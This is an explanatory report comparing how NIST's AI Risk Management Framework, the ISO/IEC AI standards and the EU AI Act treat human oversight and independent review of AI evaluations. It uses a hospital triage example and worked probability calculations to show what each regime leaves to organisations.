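The appendix also says that people bring their own biases into the design, evaluation and use of AI, and that an opaque system can make these biases worse. In some perceptual tasks, a person and an AI system together may make more biased decisions than either would alone. In other cases they complement each other and do better. People also interpret the same output or explanation differently, depending on their skills and preferences.

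Near the end of the framework, NIST writes that the degree to which people are "empowered and incentivized to challenge AI system output" needs further study, and that data on how often and why people overrule deployed systems may be useful. NIST therefore included several provisions on human oversight while still regarding it as an open question whether overseers would feel free to disagree with the system.

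Data on overrides would help, but they are easy to misread. If nurses change 1% of the rankings, the software may be very accurate, or the nurses may have stopped checking them. To tell which, the hospital has to know how many rankings were wrong. It could have a physician re-examine a random sample of the unchanged rankings.

In 2024, NIST published a companion document for systems that generate text, images and other content, the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1). The profile lists human-AI configuration as one of twelve risks. The risk is that people may treat a chatbot as if it were human, become emotionally attached to it, rely on it too much or distrust it without good reason. The 2023 framework used the term neutrally for any division of work between people and AI.

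One of the profile's suggested actions is to keep tests of people's proficiency separate from tests of the model's capabilities. This matters for oversight because a nurse using a good model can get excellent results even if she can't spot its mistakes, a weakness that shows only when the model is wrong.

The profile adds less about human oversight than one might expect from a document about chatbots. According to the text reprinted in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*, the public working group behind it focused on governance, the origin of content, testing before deployment and incident disclosure. The suggested actions mainly address those subjects. NIST said later versions would cover more of the framework's outcomes.

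### People who review the evaluation

NIST has no single provision for evaluation review, and the relevant outcomes are spread over three of the four functions.

Measure 1.3 comes closest, with regular assessments that involve "internal experts who did not serve as front-line developers", independent assessors or both. The organisation also consults users, outside experts and affected communities as far as its own risk tolerance requires. The hospital, or the company that sold it the software, would have to name the assessors, show that they didn't build the system and record their advice.

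Measure 1.3 sets a lower standard than product certification, which separates the evaluator from the reviewer. Under Measure 1.3, a colleague of the developers who didn't help develop the system can both run the tests and judge them. Assessors only have to be "involved", and that wording doesn't require anyone to respond to their findings.

Elsewhere, NIST recommends more separation between roles, but in softer language. According to Appendix A of the framework, the people who verify and validate a system should "ideally" be different from those who test and evaluate it. The Playbook page on Govern describes structures in which testers are independent of developers and report to risk managers or directly to executives. Developers can't easily bypass testers in these structures, and the testers are less exposed to groupthink and the sunk cost fallacy.

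According to myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-1.3*, an unofficial copy of the Playbook entry, organisations should also check whether testers and overseers have enough independence, stature and resources to do their work, and whether people have an incentive to find risks. An organisation that took this seriously would record who decides whether reviewers are promoted and what happened the last time one of them objected to a release.

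Under Measure 2.13, the organisation evaluates whether its metrics and testing processes are effective. The audits that found defects in SWE-bench and FrontierMath are examples of such work. According to the Playbook entry, copied in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.13*, this is needed because metrics can look objective but still reflect their makers' biases, and people can oversimplify or game them. Under the related Measure 1.2, NIST suggests checking the external validity of every measurement, meaning whether a result from one setting holds in another. The hospital would have to record, for instance, whether test patients from a specialist clinic resemble the people who come to its own emergency department.

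Under Measure 4.2, domain experts and others involved with the system help interpret results to confirm that it works consistently as intended. The evidence would be a record of what the experts said and what changed as a result. Their input could matter a great deal in a case like Amsterdam's, where statistics showed that the bias had reversed, but people who know welfare work may have a better idea of where to look for the cause.

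### Who decides on release

After the review, the organisation determines under Manage 1.1 whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. It would have to put this decision in writing, weighing the risks against the benefits and referring to the test results. Under Govern 2.3, "executive leadership" takes responsibility for such decisions. This is one of the few outcomes in the Core that name the responsible people. NIST suggests that executives also declare how much risk they will tolerate and give each level of management the power and resources to control that risk.

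Under a third outcome, Measure 2.6, the organisation demonstrates that the system is safe and that the remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance", which the organisation itself chose under Map 1.5. The Playbook advises the organisation to set a maximum risk above which it will not deploy the system. This maximum restrains managers only if they set it before they see the results. The Playbook also advises considering a "no-go" decision if mapping the risks proves too difficult.

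According to NIST's Playbook, go/no-go decisions can take stakeholder feedback into account but should remain independent of stakeholders' "vested financial or reputational interests". Govern 2.3 makes executives responsible for these decisions, and an executive who has promised investors a launch date has both kinds of interest. A company could resolve this conflict by giving a board committee or an outside reviewer a veto. NIST mentions board committees as an option but doesn't recommend a veto.

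### What NIST leaves to each organisation

None of the 72 outcomes in the Core sets a numerical requirement. The comparison below shows how close the framework comes to a standard on four points relevant to human oversight.

| Point | Closest advice from NIST | Left to the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Evaluate whether oversight works before deployment (Playbook, Map 3.5) | The design of the trial and the share of errors that overseers must catch |
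| Workload | Match oversight resources to the level of risk (Playbook, Map 1.5) | Cases per person and time per case |
| Qualifications | Develop proficiency standards and training (Playbook, Govern 3.2 and Map 3.4) | Education, experience and any examination |
| Stopping | Cease development and deployment if the risk is unacceptable (main text) | What counts as unacceptable, and who says so |

NIST sets no minimum education or experience for someone who reviews the safety evaluation of an AI system, whereas the certification rules set one for anyone who reviews the audit of an AI management system.

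The framework's advice on stopping is firmer than the rest. NIST writes that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" if a system presents unacceptable risks, such as when significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present. Work can resume once the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. A reviewer could quote this rule to a manager who is reluctant to stop, but the manager could reply that the risk is acceptable, and the framework offers no test to settle the disagreement.

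Someone who buys or depends on an AI system therefore learns little from the claim "we follow the NIST AI RMF" alone. Two hospitals using the same triage software could both make the claim honestly, even if nurses at one catch 90% of the software's errors and nurses at the other catch 30%. A buyer learns more by asking for the documents behind the claim, especially the dated risk tolerance, the results of any oversight trial and the reviewers' objections.

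The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), for example, links its requirements to the functions of the AI RMF. Before releasing work done with AI, the reviewer should be able to say honestly that "if this is wrong, it's on me". Uses flagged as higher-risk need a more detailed account of the risks, the human review and the safeguards.

Oregon's check may well make people read more carefully, but it shows that the reviewer accepts the blame, not that they can find the errors. A reviewer who has missed a mistake can sincerely make the same statement.

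For repetitive work such as turning scanned pages into text, the State of Oregon allows that checking a sample may be enough. That is reasonable, but its value depends on the size of the sample. If 2% of the pages contain an error and the reviewer checks 50 at random, then

chance of seeing no error = 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%.

So in more than a third of such checks, the reviewer would find no faulty pages in a batch of 10,000 that contains about 200. If the reviewer sampled 200 pages, this would happen in about 2% of checks.

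### The case for flexibility

NIST deliberately set no numerical limits on acceptable risk. It wanted the framework to be "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive", to apply to any AI technology and to work under different legal systems. It also argues that acceptable risk depends heavily on the setting and changes over time. NIST says organisations should follow any existing rules on risk from a regulator or profession and define a reasonable tolerance themselves where none exist.

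This is a good argument against a universal number. A rule that overseers must catch 95% of errors would be far too strict for film recommendations and possibly too lax for insulin doses. A limit of 20 cases an hour might suit welfare files but be meaningless for someone who monitors a power grid. A fixed figure can also lead organisations to design easy trials to reach it. Small organisations might give up on the framework if it set requirements they couldn't afford.

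The argument is weaker against a duty to measure detection rates. NIST could let each organisation choose its own rate and still make it a Core outcome that organisations with high-risk systems decide in advance what result they would accept, test their overseers and record the result. This would work in any sector, and the Playbook already includes most of it as optional advice.

NIST also concedes that there may be settings where a risk management framework is "not yet readily applicable", as long as people cannot agree on how to specify tolerable risk. These probably include some of the most serious cases, such as a general-purpose model that may have dangerous capabilities, for which no profession or sector has an established level of acceptable harm.

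NIST didn't claim to know whether the framework makes AI systems safer. In *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023), a short chapter of the framework, it left the evaluation of the framework's effects to future work and encouraged users to check whether their own risk management had improved.

### The revision

NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework. It had planned a formal review by 2028, but according to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In August 2026 the notice still described the revised version as in progress. NIST will update the Playbook only after it finishes the framework.

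The revision could affect human oversight, even though oversight is not one of those three subjects, because NIST put Govern 3.2, the provision on oversight roles, in a category whose heading is about "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility". Govern 3.2 itself mentions none of these, so NIST can keep it unchanged under a new heading. Govern 3.1 will be harder to preserve. It recommends that a diverse team inform decisions about risk, and its examples of diversity include disciplines, experience and expertise as well as demographics. Deleting the whole provision would therefore also remove a reason to have people from different disciplines, such as a nurse and a statistician, review the same test results.

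More specific requirements could come from profiles, which adapt the framework to a sector, a technology or a type of use. NIST proposed a profile for critical infrastructure in April 2026. A sector profile avoids the main objection to numerical requirements, which is that uses of AI differ too much for one number to suit them all. Operators of power grids and water systems have more in common with each other than with a film service, so they could agree on how many alarms one person can monitor or how often to test whether that person notices a false reading.

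## What do the ISO/IEC standards and the EU AI Act require?

The EU AI Act is a law, so companies and public bodies will have to arrange human oversight for every AI system it classes as high-risk. The ISO/IEC standards are voluntary. An organisation can be certified against one of them, ISO/IEC 42001, while the related documents on risk, control and human oversight mainly offer technical advice. The Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework all leave open what share of errors an overseer has to catch.

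### Requirements and guidance in the ISO/IEC standards

In an ISO/IEC standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks guidance. An auditor can hold an organisation to the requirements. Guidance describes a good way of meeting them, but the organisation may choose another.

According to the Standards.ie catalogue entry *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), ISO/IEC 42001 covers setting up, running and continually improving an AI management system, and it applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI products. A company that sells software for ranking emergency patients and the hospital that buys it could therefore each get a certificate, for different work.

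Every organisation that wants the certificate must meet certain requirements, such as those on risk assessment, staff competence, internal audits and management reviews. An annex also lists controls, which are specific measures against AI risks. The organisation compares its own risks with the list, adopts the controls it needs and justifies leaving out the rest.

The control on verification and validation calls for the organisation to define and document how it will check an AI system and by what criteria. The software company might write that it will test the ranking on 2,000 past patients and accept dangerous underestimates in at most 1% of cases, or in at most 5%. The standard sets no figure, so the auditor checks that the company set criteria and applied them.

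The controls on responsible use matter more to the hospital. They require it to have processes and objectives for using the software and to keep to the intended use. The accompanying guidance suggests human reviewers with the authority to override the system's output. A hospital can follow this guidance by appointing such reviewers, without measuring how many wrong rankings they notice.

ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives guidance on managing AI risks, adapting the general method of ISO 31000, an older risk management standard. A hospital could use it to treat inattentive oversight as a risk with a cause (too many alerts), a likelihood and a remedy. However, the standard sets no requirements, so the hospital cannot fail an audit against it.

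ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024) is a technical specification, a type of document that ISO uses for subjects still under development. It covers controllability, meaning whether a person or another system can take control of an automated AI system. It deals with observing the system's state, changing that state, and handing over control, including the cost of a handover and the uncertainty during it. In the hospital, a nurse who switches the software off needs to know which patients it has already ranked, and somebody has to re-sort the queue by hand. Controllability does not ensure that the person at the controls will see a reason to intervene.

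ISO/IEC 42105 is the only one of these documents devoted entirely to human oversight, and it has progressed slowly. In April 2025, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) listed it as a committee draft, an early stage of the ISO process. By November it had become a draft international standard, and national standards bodies invited public comments. The German body accepted comments until 16 February 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105 Information technology* (2025). Neither that entry nor its British counterpart, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42105 Information technology* (2025), gives a date for a final standard. Its title includes "Guidance for human oversight of AI systems", so even after publication it would probably contain no requirements for a certification body to certify against.

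### ISO/IEC 42001 compared with the AI RMF

NIST has published a crosswalk, a table that matches each outcome in the AI RMF with the parts of ISO/IEC 42001 on the same subject. It uses the final draft of the standard. These are the matches for the outcomes most relevant to human oversight and evaluation review:

| AI RMF outcome | Matching parts of ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|
| Map 3.5: oversight processes | Processes for responsible design and development; technical documentation; information for users |
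| Measure 1.3: assessors who did not develop the system | Risk assessment; internal audit programme; impact assessment |
| Measure 2.13: quality of the tests | Verification and validation; operation and monitoring |
| Manage 1.1: decision to proceed | Verification and validation; responsible design and development; responsible and intended use |

The parts of the standard that NIST matched with Map 3.5 help an organisation define and document its oversight, but none of them is mainly about assessing it. NIST matched the guidance on verification and validation with about a dozen other outcomes, but not with Map 3.5. So a company that relied on the crosswalk to cover Map 3.5 would probably end up with a design procedure and a user manual, though it could add a trial with planted errors on its own initiative.

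ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter about independent assessment than Measure 1.3, which only recommends involving people who did not develop the system. Organizations that want ISO/IEC 42001 certification must conduct an internal audit. However, the internal auditors examine the management system, so they may never check whether a particular test measured the right thing.

A crosswalk shows that two documents deal with the same subject, but gives little indication of how demanding either one is. It can also contain errors. For Govern 3.2, on oversight roles, NIST's table lists B.3.2 as "Management review inputs", but elsewhere it lists B.3.2 as "AI roles and responsibilities". The second title fits Govern 3.2 much better, so it is the better guide for anyone using the table as a checklist.

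### Which systems the AI Act treats as high-risk

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules on human oversight apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that must undergo an outside assessment under one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I. It can also qualify if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services.

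Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably have come under Annex III, which includes software for evaluating whether people are eligible for public benefits. Under the Act, the city would have been both the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. More often the provider and deployer are separate organisations, like the software company and the hospital, and the Act divides oversight between them.

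A general-purpose assistant can also count as high-risk. If its provider presents it as suitable for nearly everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. A line in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes the same uses. (The models behind such assistants have separate rules and a code of practice.)

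### Adding a person does not change the classification

The European Commission states in its draft guidelines that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules by having an employee approve every output. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human review does not change. High-risk systems are required to have human oversight, so its presence cannot be a reason to classify a system as not high-risk.

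Systems in Annex III that pose no significant risk can qualify for a limited exception if the provider shows that at least one of four conditions applies. Systems that profile people cannot qualify. Human involvement can help show that the software does a narrow procedural task, prepares something for a person, or improves work that a person has already finished. For example, a program that corrects the spelling in a caseworker's finished letter might qualify, but requiring a caseworker to click "confirm" is not enough to qualify a program that scores the applicant.

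The Commission would also assess a provider's software modules as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone. This closes a loophole that would let a provider split its software into modules that each look harmless, such as one to collect documents, one to summarise them and one to suggest a result.

Under the Commission's section on human involvement, adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class, even if the reviewer can overturn its output. Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance firm, describes the draft less strictly in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reporting that a system stays high-risk if the added person cannot in fact overturn the output. This might suggest that adding a person who can overturn it would change the classification. The power to overturn an output matters later, when the provider has to comply with Article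 14.

The guidelines are a draft and would not be binding even in final form, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. It plans separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, already has a detailed *Human oversight guideline*, based on the Act's June 2024 text.

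### Article 14: a system that people can oversee

The AI Act's main provision on human oversight is about operational oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the provision as it stood after the July 2026 amendments.

Article 14(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. If a screen shows only a risk score, even a conscientious employee can do little with it, and the provider cannot put all the blame on that employee.

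Under **Article 14(2)**, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight is particularly meant for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so a provider should not use it to excuse a poorly tested model.

**Article 14(3)** requires oversight measures in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used. The provider can build them in, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of the triage software might build in a warning for missing data and instruct the hospital to have a physician confirm every downgrade.

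**Article 14(4)** lists five abilities. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies.
- Remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations for a person to decide on.
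- Interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available.
- Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene or stop the system, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. In an emergency department, a blank screen would hardly be a safe state, but the old manual queue might be.

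The item on automation bias is the weakest of the five because it requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of the tendency, and a person who is aware of it may still give in to it. A provider could arguably comply with a paragraph in the manual and a short training video.

How much the other items require depends on the word "effectively". On a strict reading, people cannot effectively oversee a system if typical users miss most of its errors in a realistic trial, whatever controls it has. On a lenient reading, the provider only has to make oversight possible, since it doesn't control the hospital's staffing or how tired the nurses are. The lenient reading is partly justified, because no provider can guarantee a detection rate in a ward it has never seen. But the provider can run a trial with ordinary nurses and an ordinary workload before it sells the product. If those nurses miss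 most of the errors, the design is probably at fault, and a better-staffed hospital may not be able to fix it.

Enforcement is difficult on either reading. Bauer points out that the Act requires a capability, while a regulator or customer mostly sees a procedure, such as someone being assigned and trained. To get evidence of the capability, a tester has to create situations in which the system is wrong.

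**Article 14(5)** adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to match faces in a crowd against a list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

As in certification, a second check helps most if the two people make their mistakes independently. If a system produces 50 false matches a day and each checker wrongly confirms 20% of them, one checker would allow 10 groundless stops a day and two independent checkers would allow only 2. Requiring them to check "separately" preserves much of that benefit, which shrinks if the second checker can see that a colleague has already confirmed the match.

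In Baum and Laux's terms, this rule puts people in the loop, because they must confirm the system's output before anything happens to the person on camera. The powers to override and stop a system under Article 14(4) also suit someone on the loop, who has to step in to prevent a default from taking effect.

The two-person rule does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national lawmakers consider it disproportionate. This is a large exception, because police and border authorities are among the most obvious users of this technology. A second check would also do the most good in their work, since their mistakes can deprive people of their liberty.

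### Article 9: testing and acceptable risk

Article 14 doesn't specify how a provider should find out whether its oversight measures work. The European Commission's *Article 9* addresses this through the provider's duty to manage risks for as long as the system exists. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks, estimate how serious they are, take measures against them and revise its analysis as data come in from actual use. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information.

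The provider must test a high-risk system before placing it on the market, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". So it must decide what counts as a pass before testing, which is more than any outcome in the AI RMF Core requires. Article 9 doesn't explain what makes a threshold probabilistic. A natural interpretation is that the provider should state how confident it needs to be, as in "we are 95% confident that fewer than 1% of rankings are dangerously low".

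To support that claim, the company needs about 299 independent test cases without a single dangerous ranking. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of such a run would be

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 5%.

With only 50 error-free cases, the chance would be about 61%, so the result would provide almost no evidence for the claim. A threshold without a confidence level would not show the difference.

Article 9 also requires the tests to ensure that the system complies with all the requirements in the same section of the Act, which includes Article 14. There is therefore a good case that the provider must test whether people can oversee the system, against a threshold set in advance. *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), by the German technical association VDE, comes close to this reading. It treats oversight as a risk control that the provider has to implement and verify, and notes that the technical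 documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures.

A provider could object that "testing" may mean checking that the stop button works and that the manual is complete. Article 9 does not expressly rule this out. Even a provider that accepted the stricter reading would choose its own threshold. If it required 95% confidence that nurses catch at least 60% of planted errors, a trial in which they caught 26 out of 40 would fail, because the true rate could be as low as about 50%. With a threshold of 40%, the same result would pass.

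After testing and countermeasures, Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act requires that the residual risk of each hazard, and of the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who makes this judgement or by what criterion. It also doesn't require that person to be separate from the people who built the system, whereas ISO/IEC 17065 requires reviewers to be separate from evaluators. For many systems, the provider can therefore make this judgement alone, without the people exposed to the risk ever learning of it.

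Article 9 is more specific about the order of countermeasures. The provider should first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as this is technically feasible. It should then control the risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It also has to consider how much knowledge and experience it can expect the deployer to have. For example, a company that sells to small hospitals cannot assume that a specialist in medical statistics will monitor the system. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

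### Article 26: competent people with authority

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the hospital, as the software's deployer, must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the consolidated law, shows that the July 2026 amendments left the sentence on oversight unchanged.

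Each word in the list rules out a familiar kind of token oversight. An overseer needs competence to recognise a wrong ranking and authority to change it. "Support" could reasonably include enough time per case, though the article sets no minimum time and no qualifications. Deployers remain free to organise their own staff and resources when they carry out the measures specified by the provider.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, reviewers saw only an unexplained score. Under the AI Act, the provider of a system like that would have to explain how overseers could interpret the score, and the authority would have to explain why it considered its staff able to review the score.

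Deployers such as the hospital must monitor the system. If they have reason to think that it may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. NIST recommends something similar for unacceptable risks, but the law does not require hospitals to follow that recommendation.

The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. Logs can show a later investigator how often nurses overrode a ranking and how long they took, if the system records this. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Deployers must also tell people when they use an Annex III system to make decisions that affect them, which at least lets those people ask who checked the result.

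Police who use biometric identification on recorded material, such as footage from a crime scene, may not make a decision with adverse legal effects for someone based solely on the system's output. This rule was written for law enforcement, which has an exception from the two-person check.

### Article 43: who assesses the system

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, someone has to assess whether it meets these requirements, and this assessment is the part of the Act closest to evaluation review. The amendments of July 2026 also changed Article 43, but the European Commission's *Article 43* page still shows the earlier text, which assigns the assessment as follows.

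The provider assesses its own system, without an outside body, in seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, education, law enforcement, migration and essential services. A company that sells software for rejecting job applicants would check its own compliance, and so would a city with a system like Smart Check.

Biometrics is the exception within Annex III. A provider of biometric systems may assess itself only if it has applied harmonised standards, which are European standards written to support an EU law, or certain specifications from the Commission. If no such standard exists, or the provider has applied one only in part, the system must be assessed by a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority does the assessment instead.

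Products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, follow the assessment procedures in those laws, with the AI requirements added. A notified body is usually involved, because a product counts as high-risk by this route only if its product law already requires an outside assessment. Software that ranks emergency patients could therefore be assessed by different reviewers depending on whether it is also a medical device.

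The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the procedure for biometric systems, in which the notified body examines the provider's quality management system for design, development and testing, and the AI system's technical documentation. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it can carry out its own. It can therefore learn more about the product than an auditor can under ISO/IEC 42001.

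Self-assessment is practical because the provider knows its system best and there may not be enough qualified outside bodies to examine thousands of products. Under the Act, the Commission can extend outside assessment to the other areas of Annex III, but it has to consider the capacity of notified bodies and how well self-assessment has worked. The drawback of self-assessment is that the provider judges its own system and profits from a favourable result. Authorities can check afterwards, but by then the system may already have affected many people.

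A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial. The reviewer of such a system must therefore judge the planned changes as well as the current version.

### What the European standard on human oversight is meant to add

The Act leaves many details to harmonised standards. A provider that applies one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The presumption applies only after the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal, according to a note for buyers in Intertek Inform's *I.S. EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026).

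ISO/IEC 42001 became a European standard in 2026, but the new edition changes none of its requirements or guidance, according to BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026). A certificate to the new edition therefore does not prove compliance with the AI Act. A separate standard, EN 18286, covers quality management specifically for the Act. BSI published it in July 2026 and advertised a presumption of conformity in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), but a provider should still check that the standard is cited in the Official Journal before relying on that presumption.

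The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. The British version has been out for comment since 30 July 2026, according to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The standard will provide terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Because the standard will contain requirements, it could go further than ISO/IEC 42105.

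The public abstract gives no detail about those requirements. VDE described the plans in February 2026, when human oversight was still to be part of a broader standard, EN 18229-1. The planned topics were the link between oversight and risk management, technical measures in the system, measures for deployers, special rules for remote biometric identification, and information for the instructions for use, including the competence that a deployer's overseers need.

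These would fill some gaps, for instance by showing a provider how to specify the training that a night nurse needs. But neither the abstract nor VDE's list mentions a trial with planted errors, a minimum detection rate or a maximum workload. If the final text also omits them, a provider could follow it completely and still not know whether its overseers catch any errors.

The standard could also reduce outside review. Without harmonised standards, a notified body has to assess a provider's biometric systems. Once harmonised standards cover the Act's requirements and the provider applies them in full, the provider may assess the systems itself. The standard's quality therefore matters more for these systems, because the standard would partly replace an independent reviewer.

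### When the duties apply

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They now apply from **2 December 2027** to systems in Annex III and from **2 August 2028** to those in products under Annex I. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the amendments also reduce the burden for AI safety components of products in Section A of Annex I.

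According to the Commission's draft guidelines, the Act generally exempts systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A city could therefore keep using an old welfare model for years before these rules apply to it.

Until then, a buyer who wants evidence that oversight works largely has to ask for it in the contract. Bauer notes that the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. Member states must put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It will help some injured people by requiring companies to disclose evidence and by letting courts presume a defect in certain cases, but it applies after the harm. Buyers can use the contract to require a trial with their own staff before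 the system goes into use.

| | Binding? | Whose oversight? | Must anyone show that it works? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | No | People who oversee a system, and people who assess it | No, but the Playbook recommends testing it | Nobody, unless a contract or policy provides for it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No, but its requirements apply to anyone who wants the certificate | The organisation's management of its own AI | No set measure; the organisation chooses its criteria | Internal auditors and, for a certificate, a certification body |
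| ISO/IEC 42105 (draft) | No, guidance only | People who oversee AI systems | No | Nobody |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The deployer's overseers, with the means that the provider supplies | The provider must show that people can effectively oversee the system, but the Act sets no detection rate | The provider in most areas of Annex III; a notified body for some biometric systems and many products |

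## What separates an effective review from a formality?

A review is effective if the reviewer can change the outcome, has enough information to recognise a problem, can concentrate on the work and wants to find what is wrong. If one of these is missing, the review is likely to be a formality, even if the paperwork looks the same. The AI Act sets no detection rate, so telling the two apart requires other criteria.

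The four conditions come from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, which combines psychology, law, philosophy and computer science. They treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and ask what a person needs to do that. They had operational oversight in mind, but the conditions also suit evaluation review. Suppose a company has tested a medical chatbot in 10,000 simulated conversations and asks a reviewer to check the evaluation before release.

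### Power to change the outcome

The first condition Sterz and colleagues set is causal power, which means the overseer must be able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that staff can disregard the ranking and report problems to the provider. An option counts even if it is unattractive, such as halting a whole production line, but "pseudo-options" don't, such as a broken stop button or actions that the workplace ignores by default.

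The chatbot's reviewer has causal power over the release if her objection blocks it until a named executive overrules her in writing. If her objection only goes into a comment field while the launch proceeds on schedule, she has a pseudo-option. A harder case is a reviewer who may block the launch, but whose veto would cost the company millions and who has never seen anyone use one. She still has causal power as Sterz and colleagues define it, but she may not be willing to use it.

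The reviewer also needs powers short of rejection, such as ordering a new test. Often the evidence is too thin to tell whether the chatbot is safe, and a reviewer who can only approve or reject may then approve because she has no clear reason to reject.

### Access to the relevant information

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to make the decision, though Sterz and colleagues don't require perfect knowledge. The overseer has to understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she can intervene and what would probably happen if she did.

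A reviewer who receives only a summary stating that 99.9% of the answers were safe has to trust whoever graded them. With the transcripts, she can read the answers and disagree with the grades. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, for example, a model's written reasoning showed signs that it had memorised part of a solution, but the score recorded an ordinary success.

A reviewer needs a summary as well as the raw transcripts, because nobody can see a pattern in 10,000 conversations by leafing through them. She also needs a list of the runs that the evaluators discarded, with their reasons. She, not the developer, should choose which transcripts she reads, because the developer's selection may be unintentionally unrepresentative.

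The order in which the chatbot's reviewer sees the material also matters. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who see a system's output before judging a case tend to notice the information that fits it. The reviewer could judge first, as the engineers did in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, by grading a set of transcripts before she learns the automatic grades or the developer's conclusion.

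### Attention and time

The third condition is self-control, meaning the overseer can decide on any available course of action and carry it out. A person who is severely short of sleep lacks it. So does someone whose job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander, so self-control depends partly on how the employer designs the job. Reading harmless chatbot conversations is this kind of work. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a serious problem and a reviewer reads 40 a day, she will come across one every 25 working days on average.

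Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure separately, as an obstacle to an overseer's knowledge and, in extreme cases, power. Someone with a few seconds to react may not understand a warning or manage to press the button. According to a summary by the University of Michigan's Ford School (2025), Ben Green, a professor there, told the *Financial Times* that people who oversee algorithms have many cases and tight schedules.

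The useful figure for evaluation review is the time per item. A reviewer with two eight-hour days to read 300 transcripts has an average of 3.2 minutes for each. That may be enough for a short exchange about a headache, but it is hardly enough for a long conversation in which the reviewer has to look up whether two medicines interact.

### Motivation

An overseer also needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other interests. A racist who oversees university admissions could have all the power, knowledge and concentration he needs and use them to reject well-qualified applicants. Ordinary conflicts between roles are probably more common. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who has to correct unfair rankings but also invite only the best candidates. The manager can correct the unfairness only by inviting people who look less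 suitable on paper.

A reviewer has a similar conflict if her bonus depends on the launch date, or if she is a contractor who hopes the developer will hire her again. Paperwork can also discourage objections. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may let a doubtful output pass if they don't think they could justify overriding it. A company could reduce this effect by requiring equally detailed reasons for approval.

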